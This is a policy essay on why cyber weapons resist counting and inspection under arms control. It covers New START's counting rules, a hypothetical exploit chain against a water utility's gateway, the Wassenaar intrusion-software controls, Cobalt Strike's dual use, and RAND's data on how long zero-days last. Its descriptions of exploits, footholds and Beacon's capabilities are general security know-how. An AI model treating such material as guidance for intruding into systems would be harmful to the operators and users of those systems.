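# Why cyber capabilities resist counting, inspection and numerical limits, and how far the same is true of AI models

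## What a numerical arms limit needs and what a cyber capability is made of

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to restrict the weapons they hold or how they use them. The best-known agreements cap the number of battleships, missiles or warheads on each side. An offensive cyber capability is the ability to enter other people's computer systems without permission and to copy, alter or destroy data there, or to disrupt the machinery those computers run. Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, put the number of states with such capabilities at more than thirty. No treaty limits how much cyber capability any of them may hold. Proposals go back to the 1990s, but they tend to fail because it is hard to settle what to count and how an outsider would check the count. Trained AI models raise a related difficulty because a model is a file that its owner can copy.

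### How New START counted warheads

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) between the United States and Russia, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, is a good example of a numerical limit because its workings are public. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the many rules and procedures these limits required.

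The negotiators had to define a unit and a rule for counting it. For missiles they chose the re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. Each re-entry vehicle holds only one warhead, so counting the shells gives the actual number of warheads. The rule for bombers counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 weapons. Both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so an inspector who looked inside the aircraft would have found nothing, and the two sides settled on an arbitrary figure. A counting rule can evidently be quite inaccurate and still work, provided both sides apply it in the same way.

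Each state then made a declaration, a formal statement of what it held. The two governments exchanged a database of the numbers, types and locations of the limited weapons, including the number of warheads on each missile, and every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. To check the declarations, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which the hosts could cover to hide the design as long as the number remained visible. The two sides used satellites for much of the remaining monitoring, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk.

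The last requirement is that the unit stay the same between checks, which is easy to overlook because missiles meet it so well. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains that delivery vehicles and their warheads continued to count toward the treaty's limits until their owner converted or eliminated them by an agreed procedure. Eighteen inspections a year can be enough only because one missile in March cannot become forty by June.

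Russia suspended its implementation of New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the United States did not respond, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Donald Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has less reason to agree because it has more than 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks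 on nuclear risks* (2026).

### A cyber operation taken apart

Roguski, a specialist in international law, uses Trey Herr and Paul Rosenzweig's PrEP model, which divides a cyber weapon into a propagation method, one or more exploits, and a payload.

Suppose a state wants to be able to stop the pumps of a foreign city's water company. The company's engineers log in from home through a small gateway device. A researcher working for the state discovers that when a username is too long, the extra characters spill into the device's memory and the device runs them as instructions. This flaw is a *vulnerability*. It is also a *zero-day*, because the device's maker doesn't know about it and so hasn't patched it. The researcher writes an *exploit*, a program that takes control of the gateway by sending it a username crafted to trigger the flaw. This exploit controls only the gateway, so the state's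 team uses a second one, for another flaw, to get from the gateway to the computer that runs the pumps. The two exploits in sequence form an *exploit chain*.

The team leaves a small hidden program on that computer to wait for commands. The state now has *access*, a working foothold in someone else's network, which it may keep for a year without using. The *payload* is the code that eventually stops the pump controllers. The *propagation method* is how the code reaches the target. Here it is a direct connection over the internet, but an infected email attachment or a USB stick could also have worked.

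If the maker of the gateway finds the flaw and publishes a patch, the vulnerability becomes an *N-day*, publicly known but still open on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. Criminals can study the patch to work out what it repairs, then write their own exploits. If the water company updates at once, the state's exploit stops working, although the hidden program already inside may survive. Changing to another brand of pump controller would disable the payload, even if the exploit still worked. All this could have begun earlier if another country's researchers had found the same flaw independently, which specialists call *rediscovery* or *collision*.

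It is hard to say how many weapons this state had. The exploit is a file, and a thousand copies of it make the state no stronger than one copy does. If the gateway is widely used, that file gives access to thousands of networks, while the payload works at only one waterworks. The foothold, arguably the most valuable part, is on the victim's computer. Limiting the means of delivery, as the nuclear treaties do, would not help much either, because attackers adapt the route to the target. Roguski's example is the SolarWinds operation, in which the attackers got into a software company's source code and used its update servers to deliver the infected program to customers.

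Definitions have lagged accordingly. The US Defense Department acknowledged in 2011 that no international consensus existed on what a cyber weapon is, and Roguski saw no progress a decade later. (The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control regime, does define "intrusion software", but in order to control exports and not to cap what states hold.)

*Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) gives four reasons for their absence: states cannot measure one another's strength, cannot foresee the military effect of new techniques, cannot monitor compliance and would struggle to enforce a deal. The measurement problem bears most directly on numerical limits. Nobody can count weapons that their owner can regenerate at will and can never verifiably destroy. Many cyber tools also lack what Borghard and Lonergan call "universal lethality". A tank threatens anyone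 in front of it, whereas a tool for one make of pump controller threatens only that controller's owners, and only if the attacker has access. They think the skill of a state's operators may be easier to gauge than its stock of code, but they doubt that anyone could draft a treaty limiting skill. The enforcement problems they describe (attributing a violation, persuading the other parties, choosing a proportionate response long afterwards) are real, but matter only once a treaty has terms to enforce.

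### Two theories of which weapons states can limit

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare because inspectors checking a state's compliance would also see everything else at the sites they visit. Fear that the other side will cheat cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

Their model has a state B that might arm in secret and a state A that watches. In each period B can spend an amount *k* on a covert programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If the programme has not yet succeeded, A still detects it with probability τ. A deal that relies only on A's own intelligence is possible when

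δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here δ, a number below one, discounts the future. *S* is the total value the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* is what B gains from being armed, compared with its position if the deal collapses. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because A detects it or because the new weapon appears. The right side is the expected gain minus the cost. The faster B can arm and the more the weapon would change the balance, the better A's detection has to be.

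If A's spies and satellites don't reveal enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But A also learns from inspections how to fight B, and past a certain degree of openness, A would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore requires enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it endangers B, and for some weapons no such level exists.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors because nobody could start building one unnoticed. Talks on armies and aircraft failed, partly because Britain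 did not want inspectors to discover how little it had in its stores.

The article mentions cyber weapons only in passing, predicting that they would be harder to limit than warships, which are large and look unlike civilian ships. It does not test that prediction, but the prediction is consistent with what others have found. Malicious code can sit on any computer, so Roguski, like Borghard and Lonergan, concludes that inspectors would need access to a government's entire network. A thorough search would also reveal the network's weaknesses. States could instead rely on their own intelligence, but while a satellite can photograph a missile silo from a distance, looking for cyber weapons means breaking into the other side's network. Borghard and Lonergan point out that the victim may be unable to tell whether an intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack.

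Nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart, so "dual-use" (serving peaceful and hostile purposes without alteration) is a matter of degree. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) measures it by two features of the technology itself. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would learn. The prospects for arms control are best when a weapon is easy to recognise and has few other uses. They are worst when the weapon looks like its civilian counterparts and the technology is widely used, a combination the paper calls the dead zone.

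They sorted 24 technologies in this way and put cyber weapons in the dead zone, with low distinguishability and high integration on both the military and the civilian side. One of their examples is Nmap, a free program that both attackers and defenders use to scan networks for openings. A bank's security team may also want the latest exploits, to find openings before attackers do. The history of negotiations fits this classification. American and Russian delegations discussed a ban in 1996, Russia later brought disarmament resolutions to the United Nations repeatedly, and the norms that all UN members accepted in 2021 are non-binding and include no verification.

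There are two reasons for caution here. First, the United States consistently opposed the Russian resolutions, so the lack of a treaty might reflect unwillingness as much as technology. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in arms control generally, verification becomes a serious question only after both sides are open to a deal. Second, the classification suits some parts of a cyber weapon better than others. Many people use scanners and exploits for legitimate purposes. A legitimate use is harder to imagine for a payload that wrecks one plant's machinery, though an inspector would have to read the code to recognise such a payload.

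### When inspection destroys the weapon

A state cannot let inspectors read the code of its cyber weapons. Roguski argues that a cyber weapon works only while its target remains vulnerable to it, and that an inspector who has seen the code knows which vulnerability to fix. The inspector's government can then patch its systems and update its malware detection, making the weapon useless. In the invented case, an inspector who saw the overlong username would know enough to protect the waterworks.

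Under New START, covers on re-entry vehicles let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design, and the warheads worked just as well after the count. Exploits are much harder to count without exposing how they work. An inspector can't tell whether a file is an exploit without seeing its contents, and once those are revealed, the flaw it uses can then be patched. Officials seem to regard disclosure as giving up a capability. By Roguski's account, even governments with a policy of reporting flaws to software makers report only around 90 percent of those they find, and one American official described calls for immediate disclosure of vulnerabilities as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

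The argument is strongest for zero-days. An exploit for an N-day has already lost its secrecy, and its owner relies on people failing to update their software, so inspection would do less damage. Roguski extends the point to payloads, which also depend on secrecy because detection software can be updated to recognise them. That seems right, but recognising one version of a payload does not fix the vulnerability that will let the next version in.

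### The properties that cause the difficulty

Seven properties account for most of the trouble, and they do not all damage the same part of a treaty.

| Property | What it means for a cyber capability | What it upsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intangibility | Code costs almost nothing to copy, hide or move | The unit, and any proof of destruction |
| Dual use | Attackers and defenders run many of the same tools | The definition of the limited item |
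| Perishability | A patch or a change at the target can end a tool's usefulness overnight | A declared total, which goes stale between checks |
| Small footprint | The work needs skilled people and ordinary computers, with no distinctive factory | Satellites and site visits |
| Unseen testing | A state can try its tools on private copies of the target system | The warning that rivals get from missile tests |
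| Target-dependent effects | Damage depends on the victim's systems, so nothing corresponds to yield, the explosive energy of a nuclear weapon | Any claim that equal numbers mean equal strength |
| Reuse after exposure | Whoever obtains the code can turn it on others | The assumption that limiting the owner limits the weapon |

An operation need not have all seven. For instance, access that a state has planted in a power company is perishable and hard to see, but others cannot copy it as they can an exploit.

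### The case that the obstacles can be overcome

Maurer and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counter the pessimists by pointing out that early nuclear arms control also looked unverifiable. History gives them some support. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces, but a few years later they reached a similar agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman credit the improvement in satellite surveillance in between. Missiles had also become easier to tell apart from civilian space rockets, because they now stood in hardened silos while the rockets still launched from open pads.

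The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is perhaps the more instructive precedent, because satellites could not verify compliance with it. The missiles it covered were small and travelled on mobile launchers. American negotiators began by demanding inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that they could not accept such visits to their own plants. The United States rescued the talks by proposing access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal nothing about the design of the others. Both sides knew that some violations might go undetected but judged the arrangement good enough, and the treaty eliminated an entire class of missile.

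Negotiators can solve a verification problem with better instruments or by accepting incomplete knowledge. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third option, a neutral monitor that sees everything but reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and Iraq's experience shows why they might not. Trust would be even harder to establish for cyber weapons, because the monitor would hold every party's working exploits and be a major target for theft.

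Verification in the nuclear precedents also relied on the weapons' physical properties. A sensor at a factory gate works because the missile must pass through the gate and has a size and shape to measure. An exploit has no size or shape, so better sensors will not help. Any hope of limiting cyber capabilities therefore depends on observing something else: the organisations that build the tools, the trade in them, the intrusions themselves, or what states do with the flaws they find. Roguski favours rules on disclosing vulnerabilities and international review of how states behave, while Borghard and Lonergan favour confidence-building measures, which stop short of arms control, and neither proposal sets numerical limits.

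## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software: defining a cyber weapon in law

Governments regulate the trade in hacking tools, and their rules contain the nearest thing to an agreed legal definition of a cyber weapon. The rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement established in 1996. Its 42 member states, which include the United States and Russia but not China, keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each member promises to require a licence before a company exports anything on the lists, but decides for itself which licences to grant.

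The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* traces the cyber entries to revelations around 2010 that European firms were selling surveillance technology to governments with poor human-rights records, some of which used it against journalists and activists. France and Britain took the initiative, and in December 2013 the members (41 at the time) added two kinds of product to the dual-use list: equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a national scale, and tools connected with "intrusion software".

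### The definition, clause by clause

To count as intrusion software, a program must meet a condition about evasion and a condition about what it does:

(avoids detection OR defeats protection) AND (extracts or alters data OR diverts another program)

*Avoiding detection* means escaping monitoring tools such as antivirus programs and firewalls. *Defeating protection* means getting past features that stop a computer from running code it shouldn't. The notes to the definition give three examples of these features. Data execution prevention marks parts of the memory as data, so that the processor won't run instructions stored there. Address space layout randomisation loads the pieces of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where to find them. A sandbox confines a program to a few files and functions. Software meets either criterion only if someone "specially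 designed or modified" it for that purpose.

*Extracting or altering data* is self-explanatory. *Diverting another program* is the definition's "modification of the standard execution path", which lets the program run instructions supplied from outside. Many exploits do this, including the overlong username that takes over the waterworks' gateway.

Even there, a strict reading of the definition could exclude an exploit that works perfectly. If the gateway is an old model with no monitoring and none of the three protections, the exploit has nothing to avoid or defeat.

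The 2013 Wassenaar controls cover systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" means know-how such as technical data and assistance. John King, a British export-control official, gave two reasons for excluding intrusion software in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Every piece of it is different, and controlling it could have made any infected device an export violation. For example, a traveller might have needed an export licence for a virus on her laptop.

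People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb the trade in large commercial surveillance systems, not to restrict the exploits and malware that researchers exchange. The digital-rights group Access Now thought so many people misunderstood the controls partly because the definition was separate from the list of controlled items. Exploits fit the definition but were not on the list, so a reader could easily conclude by mistake that they needed a licence. Researchers still had some reason to worry, because the know-how for writing exploits was on the list and security research produces a great deal of it.

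### Why defensive work fits the definition

A debugger, which programmers use to find faults, diverts another program's execution path by halting it partway through and making it run the programmer's commands. The drafters anticipated this and exempted debuggers by name, along with reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and a few other products.

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014), by Bratus, Capelis and two other security researchers, argued that a list of exempt products could not repair a definition built from techniques. The component of a debugger that diverts a program's execution, for example, might no longer count as a debugger if someone distributed it without the windows and buttons. Their best example is Detours, a Microsoft library that rewrites parts of a running program in memory. Developers use it to monitor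 software and patch security flaws, and malware authors use it to insert their own code. Patching a server while it runs may also involve scanning its memory for the pieces that layout randomisation has scattered, which on a plain reading of the definition defeats a protective countermeasure.

A regulator could reply that nobody *specially designed* Detours to defeat anything. That seems reasonable, but it makes the definition depend on what the author intended rather than on what the code does.

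Penetration testing is an unambiguous case. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A testing framework gives the tester exploits, a way to deliver them and a console for controlling compromised machines, so it generates, delivers and operates intrusion software. King's presentation listed commercial penetration-testing software as a controlled item, along with malware toolkits for the police. It listed open-source testing software as uncontrolled, because Wassenaar exempts anything in the public domain. Two frameworks with the same functions can therefore have a different legal status if one is sold commercially and the other is open source.

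A vulnerability report is not a program, but it can contain know-how for developing intrusion software. Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's router and emails the company an explanation of how to exploit it. The email carries that know-how across a border. King counted "bug bounty" reports, which software makers pay outsiders to submit, as uncontrolled. American officials initially read the know-how entry more broadly. Under their reading, the researcher might have needed a licence to warn the manufacturer privately, but not to publish the flaw for everyone, including attackers.

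### The American draft and its revision

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published on 20 May 2015 by the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the American interpretation. It proposed to require a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada, and it counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Officials could demand source code, and would by default refuse anything that contained or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence). They would look favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to a few allied governments.

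The Bureau received almost 300 comments, which it later summarised in *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters considered the entries too broad and technically inaccurate. Others expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, or feared that the control on know-how could cripple research. Licensing delays were part of the problem, since a company under attack may need to share its analysis with specialists in several countries within hours. Bratus and colleagues had also worried about the effect on automatic exploit generation, in which software finds bugs and writes exploits for them to show developers which ones to fix first. This work fits the description of "software that generates intrusion software" almost exactly, so a control on such software would appear to cover it.

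The Stimson Center attributes some of the trouble to officials consulting too few security researchers, and possibly to poor coordination between the American departments that negotiated the controls and those that had to implement them. Both may have contributed, but attackers and defenders use the same techniques, and better consultation would not have changed that.

The United States gave up on the draft and returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the members published three changes:

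- The controls on tools now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than "operation" and "communication".
- Ordinary software updaters, which also deliver code to distant machines, became exempt if they act only with the owner's authorisation and don't install intrusion software.
- The control on know-how no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

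The definitions of the last two terms depend on who receives the information and why. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it. So the researcher in Ohio can now email the document to the German company without a licence, but might need one to send it to a foreign broker who resells flaws to intelligence agencies. Nothing in the document distinguishes the two cases. Ruohonen and Kimppa's review of the dispute, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), still saw many difficult problems in applying multilateral export controls to offensive security tools.

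The United States took four more years to put the revised controls into law. The Bureau published an interim rule on 21 October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022, and a final rule on 26 May 2022. A new licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies ship the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence. It excludes a few heavily sanctioned countries, government customers in a longer list of countries, and some private customers. An exporter also loses the exception if it "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's authorisation. Soliman, De and Nadadur explain in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) that the final rule attached the same condition to an older exception for encryption products. This closed a potential loophole, because many hacking tools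 encrypt their traffic and some of them fall under the encryption rules.

The Bureau expected about 1,010 shipments a year in the new categories to qualify for the exception and only 50 to need a licence. That left defenders with little to object to, but it also made the control depend heavily on exporters to judge their own customers, since about 95 percent of these shipments would need no application.

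### Cobalt Strike, one program with opposite uses

The American company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, a program for penetration testers. It imitates an intruder who has already got into a network and wants to stay there. The tester runs a control server and installs an agent called Beacon on a target machine, perhaps through an infected document. Beacon contacts the server at intervals to collect commands and send back results. It can record keystrokes, copy files, steal passwords and help the tester move to other machines. The tester can also disguise Beacon's traffic as ordinary web browsing, because the client learns little from a test if its defences recognise the tool at once.

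Criminals want these features too. Ransomware gangs use cracked copies, which have the licence check removed, and the SolarWinds intruders also used Beacon. In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra obtained a US court order that helped them disrupt servers running cracked copies.

Beacon fits the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software well, because its operator can adapt it to avoid detection and it extracts data. The program that creates and commands it belongs to the controlled category above. All of this is true whether the operator is a tester the bank has hired or a gang that intends to extort money from it. The difference is a contract, separate from the program, in which the bank agrees to the test and specifies which machines the tester may touch.

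An investigator does have one clue, the identifying number that each licensed copy puts in the Beacons it creates. This number can sometimes connect a Beacon to a customer or to a known cracked copy. But criminals can falsify it, and even a genuine number shows at most who bought the software, not whether the owner of the target network consented.

This would make a numerical limit on such tools close to meaningless. A government could truthfully declare a hundred licences for testing its own ministries, then use one against a foreign ministry without changing the code.

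### Could an inspector apply any definition to a file?

Wassenaar defines intrusion software by what it does, and an inspector could apply most of that definition by running a file on an isolated computer and watching whether it evades the antivirus software or diverts another program. This test takes skill and time, and it reveals the flaw the file exploits, a problem Roguski sees in inspections generally. It would classify Beacon the same way no matter who was using it. Roguski also doubts that the export definition could serve as a model for arms control, because states themselves exploit vulnerabilities for police and intelligence work and would be reluctant to limit tools according to their intrusive properties.

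The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by international lawyers of how the law applies to cyber operations, defines cyber weapons mainly by effect. In the passage Roguski quotes, they are cyber means of warfare "used, designed, or intended to be used" to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. An inspector might recognise such a payload if it contained commands to drive a particular pump past its safe limits, but the exploit and foothold used to deliver it do no damage by themselves. The definition excludes spying tools, although the same foothold can be used for spying one month and sabotage the next. The effect of a program that only erases disks depends on whose disks they are.

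"Designed" and "intended" aren't effects at all, of course. Only "used" refers to something that has happened, and an inspector checking a stockpile is looking for weapons that nobody has used yet. The French armed forces ministry went further in 2019, defining a cyber weapon as a digital capability used against an adversary in connection with an armed conflict. By that definition an inspector visiting in peacetime would find no cyber weapons anywhere. (In fairness, both definitions come from work on the law of armed conflict and not from proposals for inspection.)

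Defining a cyber weapon by intent classifies the Cobalt Strike cases correctly, and the 2017 exemptions and the American licence exception both rely on purpose. But an inspector who has only a file cannot determine intent from it. The Stimson Center draws a comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing biological weapons but allows research for protection. The two kinds of research can be practically identical, and no existing arms control instrument can verify the intention that distinguishes them.

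Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", a category based on both function and consent. It would roughly cover software that, without the informed permission of the user or administrator, sends out data it did not create. This would exclude debuggers and libraries like Detours, and an inspector could at least check whether the program asks for permission. She would still need to know whether the bank had hired the tester. The definition would also miss a payload that stopped the city's pumps without sending out any data. The proposal was meant to protect dissidents from surveillance, and it looks better suited to that than the Wassenaar text, but it would be a poor definition of a weapon.

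### What licensing can do without a count

Defenders of export controls can accept most of this, because a licensing officer sees more than the software file. The exporter has to say what it is selling and to whom, so the officer can judge the likely use from the customer's identity and record. *Export Controls and Spyware* (2025), by Bromley and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identified 188 companies in 31 states that make spyware and other surveillance tools. The 43 states that have committed to using export controls against the misuse of such tools are home to 68 percent of these companies. Licensing gives these governments a record of who sells what to whom, and lets them refuse a sale, set conditions on how the customer uses the product, or prosecute a firm that exports without permission.

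At least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the European Union, including Israel, also use one of their dual-use lists, according to *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026). France and Britain have started the Pall Mall Process, whose voluntary code for states includes commitments on export controls.

The human-rights checks come mostly from the EU. Wassenaar recommends that exporting states consider the risk of human-rights violations when they sell conventional weapons, but makes no such recommendation for dual-use goods. EU governments must refuse to license dual-use exports to a foreign army or security service if there is a clear risk of their being used for internal repression. Since 2021 they have also been able to require licences for unlisted surveillance tools if the buyer may intend them for repression. This helps with products that fall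 just outside a technical definition. Bromley and Brockmann mention reports of companies exporting phone-forensics tools that needed no licence because they did not meet the listed specifications. However, SIPRI has found that governments have made only limited use of the 2021 power.

Bromley and Maletta think export controls and sanctions have had significant results, though they admit that smaller states may lack the forensic skills to police software that companies transfer electronically. Their assessment may be too generous, because reports of governments spying on journalists and political opponents, including in some European democracies, multiplied in the early 2020s, years after the 2013 controls. Exports may have been worse without licensing, but that is hard to establish.

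New entries require consensus, and Russia's objections to proposed additions have been a growing problem since 2022, according to the Stimson Center. The lists do still change. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the EU updated its own list in September 2026 to reflect decisions that Wassenaar and two other regimes made in 2025. The additions included chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits.

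Even a complete list would cover only what companies sell abroad. An agency that finds its own vulnerabilities and writes its own exploits exports nothing, so it needs no licence. Many larger states can produce some of their own spyware, though Bromley and Maletta note that even well-resourced governments buy at least some tools from private firms.

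## A collection of 200 zero-day exploits: how long they last

Licensing records don't show how many exploits an intelligence agency has written for itself, and governments keep the number secret. The best public evidence on how long such exploits last comes from a private company's records, which were obtained by RAND, an American research institute.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is based on records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They came from a company that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them, which Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to protect its identity. Governments use many of BUSBY's products, and some of its researchers had worked for governments, so Ablon and Bogart treated its collection as a stand-in for a state's. BUSBY withheld another 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent ones, because of current operations. Those were probably still working,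 so the records may slightly understate how long exploits last.

### Which exploits were still alive

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documentation. For each exploit, they looked for the dates when BUSBY found the vulnerability, when the exploit first worked reliably, and when, if ever, an outsider made the vulnerability public. An exploit "died" on that last date.

To find out whether an exploit had died, each analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes searching the web, mailing lists and databases of known flaws for function names and other identifying details. Running the exploit against the latest version of the software would have been a better test, but BUSBY rarely gave permission for it. The analysts ended up with seven categories:

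| Status in March 2016 | Exploits |
| --- | --- |
| Living: no sign that anyone else had published the flaw | 66 |
| Immortal: the maker no longer updates the product, so no patch will come | 13 |
| Rewritten: programmers removed the flaw from newer versions without noticing it, but older versions still have it | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |
| Patched after an outsider found the flaw | 69 |
| Publicly discussed, but only as an ordinary bug | 6 |
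| Disclosed by BUSBY itself | 8 |

BUSBY had 66, 79, 100 or 124 zero-days left, depending on the counting rule. Ablon and Bogart describe over half of the collection as publicly unknown, which is true only if that count includes rewritten code and some of the uncertain cases.

A treaty would need rules for other odd cases. Some exploits chain several vulnerabilities together, and about 14 percent of the entries never got beyond a proof of concept, a rough program showing that the flaw is usable. One flaw existed both in a Microsoft product and in another company's product that had copied the code. Microsoft patched its version and the other company didn't, so the flaw remained usable only in the copy. Negotiators could settle most of these cases by agreeing on a counting rule, as they did when New START counted each bomber as one warhead. The 24 uncertain cases are harder, because neither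 the owner's records nor a search by three specialists could establish whether the exploit still worked.

### How long they lived

Many of the exploits were still alive when the study ended, so averaging the lifetimes of the dead ones would have given too low a figure. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients outlive a trial. Ablon and Bogart borrowed their solution, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which uses each exploit for as long as it was under observation:

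S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here *S*(*t*) is the probability that an exploit survives to age *t*. For each age up to *t* at which at least one exploit died, *dᵢ* is the number that died and *nᵢ* is the number still alive and under observation just before that age. The calculation used the 127 exploits that were clearly alive or dead and had a known discovery date.

A quarter of these exploits lasted no more than 1.51 years, half lasted no more than 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years. The study's best-known figure is an average life of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Because some exploits were still alive in 2016, Ablon and Bogart had to estimate the rest of the survival curve to calculate this average. They assumed that an exploit's risk of dying stays the same however old it is.

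They also looked for features that predict how long an exploit lasts. They found no statistically significant difference by kind of programming mistake, operating system, type of attack, or whether the source code was open. The study had too few exploit deaths to rule out such effects, but for now a negotiator has no basis for classing some zero-days as durable and others as short-lived.

Developers can replace an exploit quickly once someone has found a suitable vulnerability. BUSBY's developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. They finished almost a third within a week and 71 percent within a month, although the slowest took 955 days. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that finding the vulnerability generally takes longer. If a treaty counted only finished exploits, a state could therefore declare none, keep a stock of promising vulnerabilities,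 and turn many of them into working exploits within a month.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

According to Ablon's slides, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* measured rediscovery by imagining an owner who checks the collection at regular intervals, discards whatever has become public since the last check, and adds new finds. The rediscovery rate is the median share discarded per check. It was 0.87 percent with checks every 90 days and about 5.7 percent with yearly checks. If the owner never discarded anything, 40 percent of the collection would have become public by the end of the 14 years.

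These rates include only flaws that became public, so they are best read as a minimum. If a Russian agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the analysts would have classed the exploit as living. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two secret collections but had only one, and they concede that public discoveries are a weak substitute for a rival's.

In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated a much higher rate, with 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities rediscovered within a year. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and looked for flaws that two people had reported independently. Most of the earlier estimates that Ablon and Bogart list are below 10 percent.

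Most of the disagreement probably comes from which flaws each study used. *Taking Stock* drew on flaws that people had reported to software makers, often for a reward. Those people search the same few popular products, frequently with the same automated tools, so they often find the same flaws. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws that would stay secret, in products from 64 vendors, and may have relied more on reading code by hand. The two studies also count different events. *Taking Stock* counted cases where the same flaw was reported twice, while RAND counted cases where a flaw BUSBY already had was publicly disclosed.

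RAND's collection more closely resembles a government's stock of exploits. But a government that concentrates on phones and browsers, where the most useful targets are, should expect a rate closer to the higher one.

### A declaration of 100 zero-days

Suppose a state declares 100 zero-days and loses 5.7 percent of the remainder each year. After *t* years it has

N(t) = 100 × (1 − 0.057)ᵗ

Of every 100 exploits, about 75 would still be unknown to outsiders after five years and 44 after 14 years. Outsiders would therefore have rediscovered 56 percent in 14 years, compared with the 40 percent that RAND measured.

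The gap arises because the 40 percent is the share of everything BUSBY ever found that was dead by March 2016, not a 14-year rate. It is not evidence that zero-days become safer with age, with outsiders finding the easy ones first and leaving the rest. About 70 percent of the exploits with a known year of discovery dated from 2008 or later, and their average age at the cut-off, counting dead exploits as if they had survived, was under seven years. At 5.7 percent a year, only about 31 percent would have died over those actual ages. BUSBY therefore lost exploits faster than the yearly rate predicts, even if the eight it disclosed itself are excluded, which lowers the 40 percent to 36.

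The survival figures also support this. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5 percent, of the surviving exploits are lost each year. An annual loss of 5.7 percent would give an average life of about 17 years.

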